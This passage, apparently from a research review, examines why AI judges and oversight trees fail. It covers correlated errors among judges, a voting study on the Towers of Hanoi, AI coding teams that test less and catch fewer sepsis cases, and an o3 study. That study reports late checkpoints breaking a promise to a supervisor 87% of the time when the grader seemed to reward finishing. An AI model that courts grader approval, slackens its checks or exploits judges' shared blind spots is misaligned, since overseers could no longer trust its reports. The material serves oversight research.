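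A majority of seven independent judges would be wrong 0.02% of the time, which is within the tree's tolerance of about 0.03% per verdict. With the correlation between judges, no number of them could bring the error below about 2% per verdict.

Kohli's estimate that nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones comes from the expression n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), which also appears under the square root in the earlier formula for the aggregate multiple. At a correlation of 0.39, the expression cannot exceed 2.6, however many judges are used. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for any panel whose judges' errors are equally and positively correlated.

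Using judges from different companies helps less than developers might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
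|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

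This kind of agreement leads a judge to accept wrong answers if it uses its own answer to decide what is correct. Out of every 100 Helm questions that both the judge and the model it evaluates get wrong, the judge would accept about 60 of the model's answers on average, compared with 33 if the two picked their wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

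Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models answered in free text. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

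Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models get higher marks and may also resemble a good judge more, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and similarity was measured on multiple-choice questions, so the results do not prove that making a judge less similar would make it fairer.

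A sub-evaluator's error rate therefore depends on which model it is judging. Before comparing that rate with the sub-evaluator's tolerance, developers need to measure it for each pairing of judge and judged model, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are nearly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

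They gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the wrong answer first gets k votes ahead is

e^k ÷ (e^k + (1 − e)^k)

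With an error rate of one in 1,000, a single attempt at each move would produce about 1,000 errors in the full puzzle. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole solution to about 0.1%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The same rule would make the tree of 64 verdicts far more reliable if sub-evaluators erred independently. With a 5% error rate and a required lead of three votes, each decision would be wrong 0.015% of the time, and the tree would fail about 0.9% of the time, down from 96%. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would take an average of 3.3 votes per decision, because the first three votes would usually agree. Sub-evaluators with a 5% error rate would then be good enough for a tree that tolerates an error rate of 0.03% per decision.

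The puzzle suited this method unusually well, with advantages that a verdict on whether an argument is convincing lacks. The prompt contained a correct strategy, the steps were small and similar, and each had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times.

Even in this puzzle, errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, until the researchers discarded badly formatted and very long answers. The model was wrong in about 10% of its very long answers, compared with roughly 0.1% of the others. Discarding both kinds of answer had little effect on the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

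Voting also raises the error rate on any step where the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer will be the first to lead by three votes 77% of the time. One such verdict among the 64 would make the tree fail on most tasks, even if the average error rate were very low. The tolerance therefore has to hold for each kind of verdict separately.

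### Agents that leave the checking to others

The calculations so far assume that an evaluator works equally well alone and in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Aligning AI Teams*, using AI agents that wrote software. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

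In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager split it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

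The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. The table shows how several arrangements compared with an ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing.

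| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. One agent responsible for the whole was more useful than many reviewers of separate parts, and group-level controls are attractive in an audit for the same reason.

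The explanation is less certain than the gap. Another AI model identified the three behaviours from the transcripts. It was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, so a good result on one task did not predict the result on another. All the models were from Anthropic.

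If evaluators behave in the same way, an error rate measured on one evaluator working alone understates how often each evaluator errs in a team. Suppose two evaluators make independent errors and each misses 20% of faults when working alone. Together they should miss 4%. But if each checks less carefully because of the other and misses 45%, together they miss about 20%, no better than one careful evaluator. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest measuring the error rate inside the team and making one agent responsible for the combined result.

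### Counting the faults that judges miss

In tests with known faults, current AI judges miss far more than the strictest tolerances allow. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,160 attempts by AI agents at benchmark tasks. Human labellers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early, and the AI judges each passed between nine and 11 of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for a judge that passed nine could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Even half would be more than 1,000 times the 0.03% tolerance in the tree. None of the automatic evaluators that judged whether agents had followed the rules did better than a simple baseline.

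*Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models can judge the design of machine-learning experiments. Each test paired a research proposal with a copy that contained one deliberate flaw. Leading models failed to identify many of the flawed copies, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured detailed, conventional-looking proposals, even when the flaw lay in the detail or the convention. Real reviews would probably be harder, because a proposal may have several flaws and there is no clean copy to compare it with.

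These tests measure missed errors directly, but only on tasks with known answers. Developers want recursive oversight for tasks that nobody can check, where they would have to assume that the measured error rate still applies.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) adds to the earlier evidence that a judge's error rate may change with the agents it assesses. The researchers kept three judges and their instructions fixed and changed the coding agents whose work they assessed. In one set of tests, all three judges accepted more of the failed work when it came from more successful agents, and they became worse at telling working code from broken code. Other datasets showed a similar tendency but did not establish a general rule.

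### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training can make the problem worse by teaching a model to aim at the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. They explain that ordinary tests cannot detect it because a model that serves the developers and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

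The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
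|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests involving harmless coding style choices, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This supports the view that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. Højmark and colleagues caution that the result applies only to the kinds of task they tested, and that the invented documents might have favoured one side in a way they did not notice.

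A model that has learned what its graders reward may make the same error throughout a task. If it writes all 64 parts and has learned that graders reward only passing tests, it may neglect the same thing in every part. The tolerance should then be close to the one for fully correlated errors. Developers should also include test cases in which the answer the grader appears to reward is not the right one.

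Adding judges may not be enough protection. In the study mentioned earlier, where a judge's pass rate rose during training while accuracy stayed at 20%, judges from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the wrong answers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also describes a system that improved its own theorem prover and used a grader that had developed alongside it. The prover appeared to beat a version designed by people only when that grader was on the scoring panel. Without that grader on the panel, the prover scored 4.03, about the same as the human design's 4.08.
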